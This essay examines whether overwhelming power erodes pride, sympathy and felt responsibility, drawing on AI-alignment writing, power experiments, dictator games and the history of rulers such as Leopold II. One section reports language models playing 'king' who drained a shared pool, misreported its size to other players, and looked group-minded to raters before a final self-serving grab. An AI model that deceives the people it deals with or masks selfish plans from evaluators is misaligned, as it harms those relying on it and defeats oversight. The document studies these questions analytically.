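Byrnes explains how approval could lead to such pride in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). (IDA is a proposed method of building capable AI systems.) In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex is confident he could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest, and Hugh would then be pleased with him. But Alex has to consider the plan before he can carry it out, and when he does, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. That thought is unpleasant, so Alex drops the plan, regardless of whether the real Hugh would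 ever find out.

Byrnes admits that Alex may deceive Hugh anyway if he has strong enough reasons. The mechanism also depends on what Alex believes Hugh admires. If Alex thinks Hugh admires ruthless winners, the mechanism will make Alex proud of cheating.

Adam Smith described something similar in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and judge themselves through the eyes of an imagined impartial spectator. He also thought this spectator often needs a real one to wake it, and that our moral feelings are most easily corrupted when indulgent friends are close by and impartial strangers are far away, a situation that is extreme in a royal court.

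Byrnes's pessimist makes much the same objection. Pride may work without an audience for a while, but in the long run it needs real experiences of approval and of getting caught. As evidence, he says people start to behave badly or strangely in isolation, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist doubts that power always has this effect and mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". But Lee had to win elections, so he still dealt with people who could remove him.

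The theory that pride evolved to make people seek others' respect gives some support to both sides. In an article by Estrada for the University of California, Santa Barbara, the psychologist Leda Cosmides points out that people "can't just stumble about, discovering after the fact what brings approval". If pride forecasts approval, it has to work before anyone else has seen the act, as the optimist says. But the forecast should change when the audience's opinions change, or when no audience worth pleasing remains.

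The approval of an imagined judge can also drift away from what is good, and a commenter on Byrnes's post about Alex pointed out that no feedback would then correct it. The pessimist's example is people who write themselves into fan fiction so that their favourite character can compliment them. The optimist answers that this is very uncommon. But powerful people have other ways to get the approval they want. A king who feels that God is judging him, for example, can appoint the bishop who tells him what God thinks.

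Contact with real people doesn't fully solve the problem, as Byrnes recognises in his "visceral reaction updating dilemma". He has AI in mind, but the dilemma applies to people too. Suppose a young official learns to be ashamed of taking bribes, which in his town come in envelopes. If his feelings never change after that, he may feel no shame twenty years later when a building firm gives his son a well-paid job, because the job doesn't remind him of an envelope. If his feelings keep adjusting to the reactions of those around him, they will follow whatever those people seem to approve of, which may be anything he does once he is powerful. Byrnes leans towards continued adjustment and notes that humans already live this way. It works tolerably well among people who criticise one another, but a ruler whose courtiers flatter him will keep learning the wrong reactions.

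Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can withstand extreme power imbalances, but only if they develop in the right way. He describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. The people Bob admires may love wine, so he takes it up and feels proud of it. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who love it too, and then take pride in being someone they would respect.

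People can acquire honesty in either way. A boy may learn it by pleasing an honest teacher. But the teacher can respond only to how honest he *seems*, and Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. A girl who hates confusion and loves working things out may instead come to admire people who explain things clearly, and so take pride in telling the truth. Byrnes explains his own honesty in this second way and thinks it is more promising for AI. Honesty of this kind should also be more likely to last when someone gains power, because they will still find confusion unpleasant.

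An agent that has always been invulnerable may find it harder to develop pride in being compassionate. Byrnes suggests that everyone learns from experience how good it is to have compassionate people around, and that this turns into pride in being compassionate oneself. People can only learn this if they have needed compassion from others. Every human ruler needed it as a child, but an agent that had never been vulnerable would have had much less opportunity to learn its value.

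### A worked example

A small model shows how these motives could combine. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that an agent commits a harmful act if

*G* > *S* + *V* + min(*pD*, *C*)

where

- *G* is what the agent gains from the act
- *S* is the pull of sympathy for the victim
- *V* is the loss of pride
- *p* is the chance of exposure
- *D* is the pain of other people's disapproval
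- *C* is the cost of silencing people or manufacturing their good opinion.

The formula uses the smaller of *pD* and *C* because the agent can either risk disapproval or give up *C* to prevent it, and will choose the smaller loss. In every row of this table, *G* is 10 and *D* is 20.

| | *S* | *V* | *p* | *C* | Total restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 15 | Refrains |
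| Almost no chance of exposure | 3 | 2 | 0.01 | 50 | 5.2 | Acts |
| The same, with strong pride | 3 | 8 | 0.01 | 50 | 11.2 | Refrains |
| The same, with strong pride but less sympathy | 1 | 8 | 0.01 | 50 | 9.2 | Acts |
| Exposure likely, but opinion cheap to control | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | Acts |

The first two rows describe the same person, equally kind and proud in both. In the first, fear of disapproval supplies 10 of her 15 points of restraint, and in the second nearly all of that is gone. Strong pride can make up for the loss, as in the third row. But power may also shrink *S*, as the study of students listening to strangers' suffering suggested, and in the fourth row, where *S* is smaller, even strong pride is not enough.

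Power may also increase *G*, since a finance minister can steal far more than a clerk can. If an agent weighs its pride against its gains, a large enough gain will outweigh it. Some people don't seem to make this trade-off. A mother who says she would never sell her child means that she would refuse any price. In the model, her *V* for that act would be infinite, so neither *p* nor *G* would make any difference.

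The pessimist's claim about contact with real people means that *V* falls over time. Suppose the proud agent in the third row loses 5 percent of its pride every year that nobody honestly criticises it. After three such years, *V* is about 6.9 and total restraint is 10.06, so the agent still refrains. After four, *V* is about 6.5 and restraint is 9.7, so it acts. Someone who tested the agent only in the first three years would therefore have found it trustworthy.

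### Moral identity and communal orientation

If pride restrains people even when they have power, power should affect them differently depending on what they take pride in. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested this in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured *moral identity*, which is how important qualities such as honesty, fairness and kindness are to someone's self-image.

In an experiment by DeCelles and her colleagues, some participants wrote about an occasion when they had felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a participant's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody would win anything. People who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, people with a weak moral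 identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one about 5.5. The researchers also surveyed working adults and similarly found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one.

The experiment's figures fit the idea that power removes inhibitions. The average of 7.5 and 5.5 is 6.5, so power could change nearly everyone's behaviour without changing the average, as in the dropped shopping example.

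This result is open to doubt, however. The experiment used the same kind of writing exercise as the restaurant study that failed to replicate, and the stakes were one chance in a lottery. Participants may have taken fewer points out of prudence, since everyone would have lost the prize if the pool had been emptied. Moral identity also made no difference among those who wrote about an ordinary day, which is strange because people who care about fairness should take somewhat less even when they don't feel powerful.

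Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, compared people who respond to others' needs (a *communal orientation*) with people who expect a return (an *exchange orientation*). In one experiment, students sat in either a professor's chair or the visitor's chair. They divided a set of tasks, some longer than others, between themselves and another participant who had not yet arrived. Communal students in the professor's chair took on more of the work, while exchange-oriented students in that chair left more for the other person.

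A chair hints at the study's purpose less than an essay about power does, so the students were less likely to guess it. But all of them had the same control over how to divide the tasks, and the chair could change only how powerful they felt. The effects of such subtle cues have also replicated poorly. Bargh had earlier reported that students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated that experiment, they found the effect only when the experimenters expected it.

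If the distinction holds, it would matter more for an agent with overwhelming power than for someone sitting in a professor's chair. People who cannot affect the agent have nothing to offer in return, so an agent with an exchange orientation would have no reason to give them anything, but a communal agent would still respond to their needs. Hume similarly expected his weaker creatures to receive compassion but not justice.

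### Felt responsibility

Other research has looked at whether power makes people feel responsible. Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2017), in *A matter of focus*, describe this feeling as an inner drive to take care of things that others cannot. They cite evidence that powerful people are more considerate when strongly committed to the other person, or when told to look after people's well-being rather than overall performance. Their own three experiments tested whether merely thinking about another person beforehand is enough.

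Participants first wrote about something good that had happened to themselves or to someone they knew. In the first experiment, 76 students then imagined organising a big sports event and made decisions that affected the athletes, such as whether to require drug tests. On a nine-point scale, those who had written about another person rated their responsibility at 6.99, compared with 6.36 for those who had written about themselves.

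The second experiment, with 85 students, compared people who imagined being a manager with those who imagined being an assistant. In the third, 89 students judged product names that another participant had supposedly invented for a contest. Students in the high-power group were told that their judgement would count for half of the final score, while the others were told that it would not affect the result. Some participants in this experiment had written about the good event as if they were in the other person's place.

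| What participants had written about | High power | Low power |
|---|---|---|
| *Manager or assistant* | | |
| Another person | 6.57 | 5.13 |
| Themselves | 5.95 | 5.46 |
| A healthy diet | 6.29 | 5.11 |
| *Judging product names* | | |
| Another person | 5.42 | 3.13 |
| Themselves | 4.01 | 3.89 |
| Another person, from that person's perspective | 4.18 | 3.74 |

Power clearly made people feel more responsible if they had written about someone else, but not if they had written about themselves. Taking the other person's perspective did not have the same effect, perhaps because people do this by imagining themselves in the situation, and so still think about themselves. Across all three experiments, the correlation between writing about someone else and powerful participants' sense of responsibility was 0.24 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.39).

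Scholl and colleagues suspect that thinking about others increases feelings of responsibility, rather than that thinking about oneself reduces them. The results from a neutral comparison group, who wrote about diet, fit the second explanation at least as well. Managers felt more responsible than assistants by 1.18 points after writing about diet, compared with 1.44 after writing about someone else and 0.49 after writing about themselves. If the second explanation is right, people may feel responsible for those in their power unless something makes them self-absorbed. The researchers set this comparison aside because many of the diet essays were about the writer's own eating habits. But self-centred essays should have brought the diet group's gap closer to that of the group that wrote about themselves, so this objection doesn't explain the result.

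The groups were small, with only about 15 people in each in the third experiment instead of the planned 25. The researchers recommend repeating the work with larger samples. They also measured only feelings, and someone who feels responsible can still do harm. For example, a guardian may lock up his ward because he feels responsible for her safety.

Even so, a sense of responsibility may grow with power. Byrnes's account of arousal implies that we react less to people who can't affect us. But a lifeguard who is alone on a beach feels more responsible for the swimmers than she would with five colleagues beside her, because nobody else can save them. Everyone would depend on an agent with overwhelming power as the swimmers depend on her. If the agent saw their dependence as a responsibility, *V* could rise as *p* fell to zero. The experiments suggest that this attitude changes easily in people.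 A short essay about a friend's good news was apparently enough to strengthen it, so years among people who talk only about the ruler could well weaken it.

### Does power reveal character?

Robert Caro argues in *The Passage of Power* (2012), part of his biography of Lyndon Johnson, that power always reveals the traits a man hid to get it. While he is still seeking power, he has to hide any traits that would make others reluctant to give it to him, and once he has it, he can stop hiding them.

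This would explain why the results of studies on power and helping vary so much and average close to zero. It also fits the experiments on moral identity and communal orientation, in which people who had seemed alike behaved differently once they felt powerful. It is also a reason to distrust good conduct in people seeking power, because kind people and patient schemers will behave much the same until they get it.

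But character only partly determines what powerful people do. In *Does power magnify the expression of dispositions?*, Ana Guinote, Mario Weick and Alice Cai (2012) measured people's usual tendencies, gave some of them more power than others, and in some cases first prompted a different way of thinking. Without that prompt, powerful people followed their usual tendencies more closely than people with little power, for example in which charities they preferred. The prompt removed this difference. This suggests that power makes people act on whatever is uppermost in their minds, which is often their character but may also be something an adviser has just said.

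The saying also treats restraint that comes from other people as a disguise. The ordinary person in the worked example behaves decently when she has a 50 percent chance of being found out and badly when she has a 1 percent chance. If most people would do the same, this tells us very little about her in particular, even if one could say that power has revealed what she was really like. She may have hidden nothing and sincerely believed that she would never do such a thing. No one could have observed how she would respond to a chance to steal a harbour before she had one.

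Finally, power may change a person's character as well as reveal it. If power only reveals character, a new governor's conduct should change soon after he realises that nobody can stop him, and then stay much the same. If power also weakens his sympathy or his pride, he should still be getting worse in his tenth year. An hour-long experiment can detect only the early change.

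## Experiments in which one player can take everything

Most psychology experiments on power only make people feel powerful. Economists have given people real control over other people's money, often in games where the others can't punish them, leave or learn who they are. These games come close to overwhelming power, though they last only a few minutes and involve only a few dollars.

### Dividing money with a stranger

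In the *dictator game*, an experimenter gives one person some money, say $10, and lets her decide how much to pass on to a stranger, who has to accept her decision. The two never meet, so someone who cared only about money would keep it all.

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of 131 papers and found that dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money on average, and 36 percent of them kept everything. The rest gave something to a person who could neither reward nor punish them. This looks like good evidence against the premise that overwhelming power removes the conditions in which social drives act, although people are much less generous in several variations on the game.

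In the ordinary game, the stranger doesn't know who the dictator is, but the experimenter does. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) kept the experimenter from knowing what each student chose. Each student went alone to the back of the room with an envelope, which in most cases held ten dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. The student kept any ten items and sealed the rest in the envelope for a stranger, so every envelope felt equally thick. Because a few envelopes had held only blank slips from the start, a stranger who received no money couldn't be sure that a student had chosen to keep it. About 64 percent of the students kept all the money, compared with roughly a fifth in a standard version of the game.

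Secrecy seems to have stopped many students from giving, as Byrnes's pessimist would expect. But about a third still gave something when nobody could find out, so they must have had some other motive, such as sympathy or pride. The size of this effect is uncertain, because such elaborate secrecy may have suggested to the students that the experimenter expected them to be selfish. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) tested the same idea in *Dictator Game Giving* and found no sign that hiding choices from the experimenter made people less generous.

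Dictators also give less when they can avoid knowing how their choice affects the other person. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) had one group of dictators choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger, or $5 for each. About 74 percent chose the even split. A second group also chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they didn't know which option was better for the stranger, because that had been decided by chance. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent didn't. Among those whose options were in fact the same as the first group's, only about 38 percent chose the even split.

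Someone who wanted the stranger to do well would have clicked the button. Many in the first group who split the money evenly probably wanted to avoid feeling selfish, and the second group could do that more easily by not clicking. The groups were small, but the result fits Byrnes's point that people have a motive to look away from suffering that would bother them. A ruler can look away more easily than a student, because he can have somebody else read the petitions.

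The most relevant variation gives the dictator the power to take the other player's money. John List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to share or keep. About 71 percent of dictators gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, only 35 percent gave anything, and when they could take all $5, only 10 percent did. Engel's analysis had found that the option to take had no significant effect on giving, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed his data and found that it clearly reduced giving, while the rest of his results held up.

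A dictator who keeps her extra $5 looks mean if the worst she could do is give nothing, but restrained if she could have taken all of the other player's money. As people's power grows, the worst thing they could do gets worse, so those who want to think well of themselves may lower their standards.

### Leaders who profit at their group's expense

In a standard dictator game, every dictator has the same amount of power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues varied that amount in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders decided alone how much money they and their followers would get. Some leaders had more followers than others, and some had more options. They could help the group or enrich themselves, but when they enriched themselves, they gained only 5 units for every 6 their followers lost. A leader who took 50 for herself therefore cost her followers 60 and left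 the group as a whole 10 poorer.

In a simple model, Bendahan and colleagues assume that a leader may enrich herself up to some limit that the group considers acceptable, and feels bad about going further. She goes beyond the limit if

*l* > *θ*

where *l* is the money she gains from each further step and *θ* (theta) is the discomfort of that step. They proposed that power reduces *θ*, so a powerful leader will break a rule for a gain that a weaker one would refuse.

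In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more corrupt when they had more followers and when they had more options. The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Its participants had said what a responsible leader should do, and the experimenters told the leaders this standard. Leaders who enriched themselves at the group's expense were therefore breaking a rule that people in their position had endorsed.

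Bendahan and colleagues had expected honest people to resist the temptations of power. People who scored as honest on a personality questionnaire did make fewer selfish decisions at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. This weakens the optimist's argument, which relies on people's pride in their own honesty. It also fits poorly with the experiment in which people with a strong moral identity took less when they felt powerful. Bendahan's experiment deserves more weight because its leaders had real power over other people's money. However, a questionnaire about honesty may not measure the kind of pride Byrnes means, since someone can refuse to cheat on her taxes without regarding honesty as an important part of who she is.

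Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and high testosterone. Bendahan and colleagues had predicted this partly because earlier studies linked testosterone to a stronger interest in rewards, less sensitivity to punishment and less accurate reading of other people's feelings. But they measured testosterone without changing it, so some other trait that goes with it could be responsible. If the finding is right, power affects different people differently. To predict how an agent would use power, a designer would need to know what motivates it besides its social drives.

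This experiment is a weak test of sympathy, though. A leader who valued a follower's money more than five-sixths as much as her own would have left it alone, but few people value strangers' money that highly. A leader could be quite sympathetic by ordinary standards and still take the money.

### Bosses and kings

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) tested restraint when players gave up much less money by holding back. It put 280 students into anonymous groups of four, and each group played once. In one version, the group started with a common pool of $120. Each player could withdraw up to $30 in steps of $3, but earned only $1 for every $3 withdrawn. The four players then shared whatever was left equally. Their total earnings were highest, at $30 each, if nobody withdrew anything.

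In some groups, the players were equals and chose at the same time. In others, three players chose first and a fourth saw their choices before making her own. The fourth player was either a "boss", who could withdraw at most $30 like everybody else, or a "king", who could take everything the three "peasants" had left.

Suppose the peasants leave $60 in the pool. A king who takes all of it earns a third, $20. If he takes none, he and the three peasants each earn a quarter, $15. Taking the money gains him $5 and costs each peasant $15. Whatever the size of the pool, the peasants together lose $9 for every $1 the king gains. A king who cared only about how much each player earned, and valued a peasant's dollar at more than a ninth of his own, would leave the whole pool alone.

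Groups with a king did much worse than groups of equals or groups with a boss. Peasants left an average of $13.41 each out of the $30 they could have withdrawn, so a typical king found about $70 in the pool. Cox and colleagues give his average take as $18.16, but by their definition this counts only what he took above the $30 that anyone else could withdraw. The average king therefore seems to have taken about $48, which gained him about $4 and lost the three peasants about $36 in total. On these figures, the average group with a king earned about $55. The best possible result was $120 and the worst was $40.

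Kings still left about $22 in the pool on average, so at least some of them held back, even though they played only once and the payment method kept everyone, including the experimenters, from knowing who had done what. But restraint cost the average king less than $2, so it doesn't suggest strong sympathy.

Kings took far less in another version of the game with the same possible earnings. In that version, each player started with $10 of her own and could contribute any of it to a group fund, where it tripled in value. A king could take the others' contributions. Peasants put in about as much as they left in the pool in the first version, yet kings took only $0.63 on average, compared with $18.16 in the first version.

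Someone who cared only about how much everybody ended up with should have behaved the same way in both versions. Cox and colleagues explain the difference by reciprocity. If the money starts in private hands, every contribution is a gift to the group, and kings respond kindly to gifts. If it starts in the common pool, peasants who withdraw money are damaging something that belonged to everyone. Kings may also have felt worse about taking money that had been somebody's own. On either explanation, the kings held back largely because of what they felt they owed people, and that depended on how the experimenters had described the money.

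A weakness of the reciprocity explanation is that kings and bosses were not reliably kinder to more generous groups once the analysis controlled for which game they were in. But the analysis included only 53 kings and bosses, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### Language models as kings

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), Abhilekh Borah turned the common pool into a test for AI by giving the four roles to four copies of the same language model, which played up to twelve rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to $120. If less than $12 was left, the pool was emptied for good. In another version, the king could also give the peasants a false figure for the pool's size before they chose.

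Borah ran each version five times per model. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, for the six models in the main part of the study.

| | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
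| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average fall compared with equals* | | 53.3% | 76.7% | 86.7% |

Results were similar for five more models from other developers. All five kept the pool going when the players were equals. When one player was king, Gemini-3.1-Flash survived every run and DeepSeek-V3.2 survived three out of five, while the other three always failed.

The results hardly changed when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the models were not just playing the part of a greedy king. Separate tests showed that ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the failures either. All six models in the table could predict almost perfectly how the pool would regrow, and at least 92 percent of the time they recognised that a sustainable strategy would earn more than taking everything at once. GPT-4o-mini scored 100 percent on choosing a sustainable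 withdrawal, but as king it took 96 percent of what was available.

The second of those tests points to a problem with treating survival as a measure of kindness. The king in the human game had to give up money to be decent, but in Borah's game even a perfectly selfish king should hold back, because the pool regrows. If the peasants withdraw $60 every round, a king who immediately takes the other $60 earns $20 and ends the game. If he waits until the last round to take it, he earns $15 in each of the first eleven rounds and $20 in the last, for a total of $185.

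GPT-4o's king behaved much like this selfish planner. It typically withdrew around $15 to $20 a round, and then about $75 in the last. Before the final withdrawal, it wrote that "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" and that the aim was to maximise its own payoff. Two people who rated samples of this king's reasoning had classed 90 percent of them as concerned with the good of the group, and its behaviour in the first eleven rounds gave little reason to doubt them.

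The king sometimes took less than a purely selfish player would. When the peasants had taken $12 each, it could have withdrawn $24 without shrinking the next round's pool, but it often withdrew only $15. Withdrawing the smaller amount cost the king just 75 cents, so the choice could reflect caution or a mistake as easily as goodwill.

Borah also compares the models with the 19 human kings and concludes that GPT-4o came closest to them, because its king took $17.40 in the first round. This comparison uses the $18.16 from the human experiment as if it were the whole amount a king withdrew. The table below uses the larger figure of about $48 and calculates the money available to each king from what the average peasant left.

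| First round | Left for the king | King took | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human kings | $70 | $48 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | $84 | $17 | 21% |
| o3 | $61 | $13 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $73 | $26 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $39 | $29 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $75 | $60 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $76 | $73 | 96% |

On these figures, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 were much more restrained than people. But the comparison overstates their restraint, because the humans played only once, while the models had eleven more rounds to consider. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o's last round, in which its king took more than the average human did.

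Kings who could misreport the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, and five of the six models usually gave a figure that was too low, which encourages peasants to take less. This rate is high, but the instructions had told each king that its announcement didn't need to be true, which comes close to suggesting a bluff. Across all six models combined, the pool's life was not measurably shorter under these kings than under ordinary ones. The chance to misreport mainly increased the king's share.

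The study provides only limited evidence about social drives. Five runs per version is very few, especially since Borah used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time. Developers have since released more capable models, which might plan better or behave differently. Language models also have no innate sympathy drive or approval drive in the sense used here. They learned how a considerate person talks from human writing and further training, which may or may not affect what they do with $60. Their failures therefore don't show that a brain-like AGI with built-in social drives would fail, but they do suggest that cooperation among equals is a poor guide to how an agent will behave as king, since ten of the eleven models cooperated perfectly as equals and only two of those ten did so under a king.

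Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave language models unequal roles, such as a school principal and a teacher. In most of the six models, the higher-ranking speaker said "we" more often and "I" less often, as human leaders tend to. Higher-ranking speakers were also somewhat more persuasive in all six. With Qwen 2.5 7B, they succeeded 30.9 percent of the time, compared with 25.0 percent for lower-ranking speakers. The persuasion experiments suggest that a language model with power over others might get its way partly because the others defer to it, but they didn't test whether the stronger speaker took advantage of the weaker one.

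### More opportunity or a changed disposition

A king can take more than a boss without being a worse person. Suppose a thoroughly selfish woman withdraws $30 as boss, the most the rules allow, and $70 as king. Only the limit on what she can take has changed. Cox and colleagues point out that ordinary fixed preferences can explain why kings took more than bosses. Such preferences can also explain the behavior of Bendahan's leaders with extra options, if some of them would have chosen a more profitable abuse all along.

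Borah found that the limit on the boss made the pool last longer, an average of 8.2 rounds compared with 4.5 under a king. Borah stresses that the limit changes only what the leader can do, not the leader's preferences. Whether power changes leaders' preferences or only their opportunities may not matter much to the people they govern, who lose their money either way. But it matters for the claim that power weakens the conditions under which social drives act. If power only provides opportunities, the drives may be as strong as ever but too weak to resist the new temptation.

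The weaker players' reactions also affect whether the pool survives, even in GPT-5's runs, which look like the clearest case of power corrupting a model. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run with a boss and in none with a king. But its boss already took about $30 every round, the most it could. The pool survived because the workers took only about $9 each, which kept total withdrawals at $57, just under the $60 that the pool could replace. In the first round with a king, GPT-5's king took about $26, less than the boss, but the peasants took almost $16 each. Total withdrawals rose to about $73, and the pool began to shrink. In samples of their reasoning, GPT-5's peasants often treated cooperation as futile because nothing restrained the king. Human peasants also left less in the pool under a king than equals did.

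So an agent's power can do damage before the agent misuses it, because people who expect to be robbed take what they can first. The king then faces a group that looks greedy, and if his restraint depends on reciprocity, he has less reason to hold back. This cycle might never start under an agent with overwhelming power, since people who can't leave or fight back may have nothing to take. But they might still hide things from the agent or avoid it, and it could mistake their fear for hostility.

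Mead (2018) looked more directly for a change in disposition, building on Bendahan's result about testosterone. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers took saliva samples from 206 people and told each of them that they had scored highest on leadership tests. Half then learned that they would be the "boss" of a group task, with control over their subordinates and the rewards, while the other half learned that they would have equal control. Everyone filled in a standard narcissism questionnaire. Mead reported that power increased the entitled and exploitative side of narcissism in people with high testosterone.

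A questionnaire offers everyone the same options, so greater opportunity can't explain this difference. Praise can't explain it either, since both groups heard that they had come top. But the bosses had only just received their role, and their answers may reflect a feeling that was gone by the time they got home.

Researchers could test whether power changes people lastingly by having some people play as king for many rounds while others play as equals, with both groups earning the same amount. A week later, everyone would play an ordinary dictator game with a new stranger. If the former kings gave less than the others, power would have changed them. If they gave as much, they had probably taken more as kings only because they could.

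## What the record of rulers shows

People who play kings in economic experiments hold power for about an hour and can take only a few dollars. Real rulers have controlled millions of people for decades, so we should learn more about overwhelming power from their conduct. But they did not come to power at random, and most of the people who wrote about them had a reason to praise or blame them.

### Acton's letter

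The best-known verdict on rulers comes from a quarrel between two historians. Lord Acton, an English Catholic and a Liberal, critically reviewed Mandell Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal that Creighton edited. According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, Creighton printed the review but complained to Acton privately. Acton's reply of 5 April 1887 survives in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*.

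Acton objected that Creighton had treated the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened, although they had created the Inquisition. Creighton thought historians should not look down on people in authority. Acton answered that any presumption should be against the powerful, and should grow with their power. "Power tends to corrupt," he wrote, "and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He had heard that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. An ordinary murderer would be hanged, but no court could try Elizabeth, so he thought historians had to judge rulers whom the law could not.

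Acton was arguing about how to judge the dead when he wrote that power tends to corrupt, and he supported the maxim with a list of names. In the next sentence, which people seldom quote, he added that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence without authority. Authority can't have corrupted the men who had only influence, so Acton apparently believed both that bad men tend to become great and that authority makes them worse.

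The historian Herbert Butterfield pointed out in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) that the maxim that absolute power corrupts could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. If absolute power corrupts everybody, a cruel king has only done what his critics would have done in his place.

Acton also wrote advice for historians, and two of his points bear on internalised standards. He says that goodness has generally been "sustained by environment" and has rarely depended on an isolated conscience, which is close to what Byrnes's pessimist says about pride. He also says that religious killing is the worst kind, because it comes from the better part of us. An inquisitor may burn a heretic out of a sincere wish to save souls, so his conscience makes him more dangerous even though it works without an audience.

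### Four explanations for bad rule

Acton's two sentences offer two explanations for bad rule, that power changes people and that it attracts the wrong ones. Robert Caro's remark that power reveals character suggests a third, that power lets people act on dispositions they already had. A fourth is that keeping power may require cruelty. In 1595, the new Ottoman sultan Mehmed III had his nineteen brothers strangled. Ottoman custom allowed the killings, and any of the brothers could have led a revolt. A gentler man in his position might have done the same, or might have lost his throne to a brother who was willing to kill for it.

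| Explanation | What we should find | What it implies for overwhelming power |
|---|---|---|
| Power changes people | Rulers get worse during their reigns, however they came to power | The agent gets worse |
| Power attracts ruthless people | Rulers who fought for power are worse than those who inherited it | It depends on how the agent got its power |
| Power lets people act on existing dispositions | Rulers differ more from one another when nobody constrains them | It depends on what the agent already wanted |
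| Keeping power requires cruelty | Rulers are harshest when they are in danger | The agent has no need to be cruel |

One reign can involve all four. A general seizes the throne because he is unusually ambitious and kills his nephews because they have a better claim to it. Twenty years later, he has a cook flogged over a bad dinner, which doesn't make his throne any safer. He may have become crueller, or he may always have wanted to treat cooks that way.

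### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908, he also ruled the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa that belonged to him personally and not to Belgium. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) treats this as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled two countries at the same time under very different constraints.

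In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament and a cabinet. According to Bueno de Mesquita, he regretted these limits but governed well within them. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. Leopold backed a large programme of public works in 1886, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children's work to twelve hours a day. He also promoted compulsory primary education and votes for all men.

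In the Congo, he set quotas first for ivory and later mainly for rubber, and he enforced them through a private army, the Force Publique. Its men earned low pay plus commissions on what they delivered. They beat, maimed and killed villagers who fell short. They also earned rewards for killing rebels and had to present severed hands as proof, so they cut hands off people who had not rebelled, including children. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed. That number is very uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand. Adam Hochschild, whose *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) made it famous, includes in it deaths from hunger and disease and a fall in births.

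Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast with *selectorate theory*, which he developed with several colleagues. The *selectorate* is everybody who has some say in choosing the ruler, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in office. If a ruler has £1 million to spend and needs ten supporters, he can give each of them £50,000 and keep half the money. If he needs 500,000 supporters, the whole sum comes to £2 each, which won't buy anyone's loyalty. He would do better to build a road, which people outside the coalition can use too. Bueno de Mesquita says in *Dateline Congo* that a leader's performance depends on "how many people a leader has to keep happy".

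The theory assumes that rulers care only about staying in office and controlling money. If it fully explains Leopold, his social drives made no difference in either country. But it fits Belgium less well than it seems to. When Leopold came to the throne, only 137,000 of almost six million Belgians could vote, and most working men got the vote only in 1893. The right to strike and the law on child labour therefore helped people whose votes Leopold and his ministers did not yet need. Fear of revolt could explain some of this, since strikes and riots had spread through the industrial south in 1886, but so could sympathy. A biographer generally hostile to Leopold, quoted by Bueno de Mesquita, thought he favoured relieving misery in a spirit of "benevolent paternalism" all his life.

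Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's rule of the Congo comes closest to showing his real character, because there he was free to choose how to govern. A kind man with nobody to please would have ruled both the Congo and Belgium kindly. But someone can be truly fond of the people he regards as his own and indifferent to everybody else. If Leopold was like that, his conduct in both countries reflected his real character.

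A general change of character fits worst of the four explanations, because Leopold was still supporting reforms in Belgium several years after he acquired the Congo. Selection may have played some part, since he inherited the Belgian throne but spent years trying to get a colony. The cruelty did little to protect his rule in Belgium, although it helped put down resistance in the Congo. The case best fits the explanation that he already wanted wealth and nobody could stop him from taking it in the Congo.

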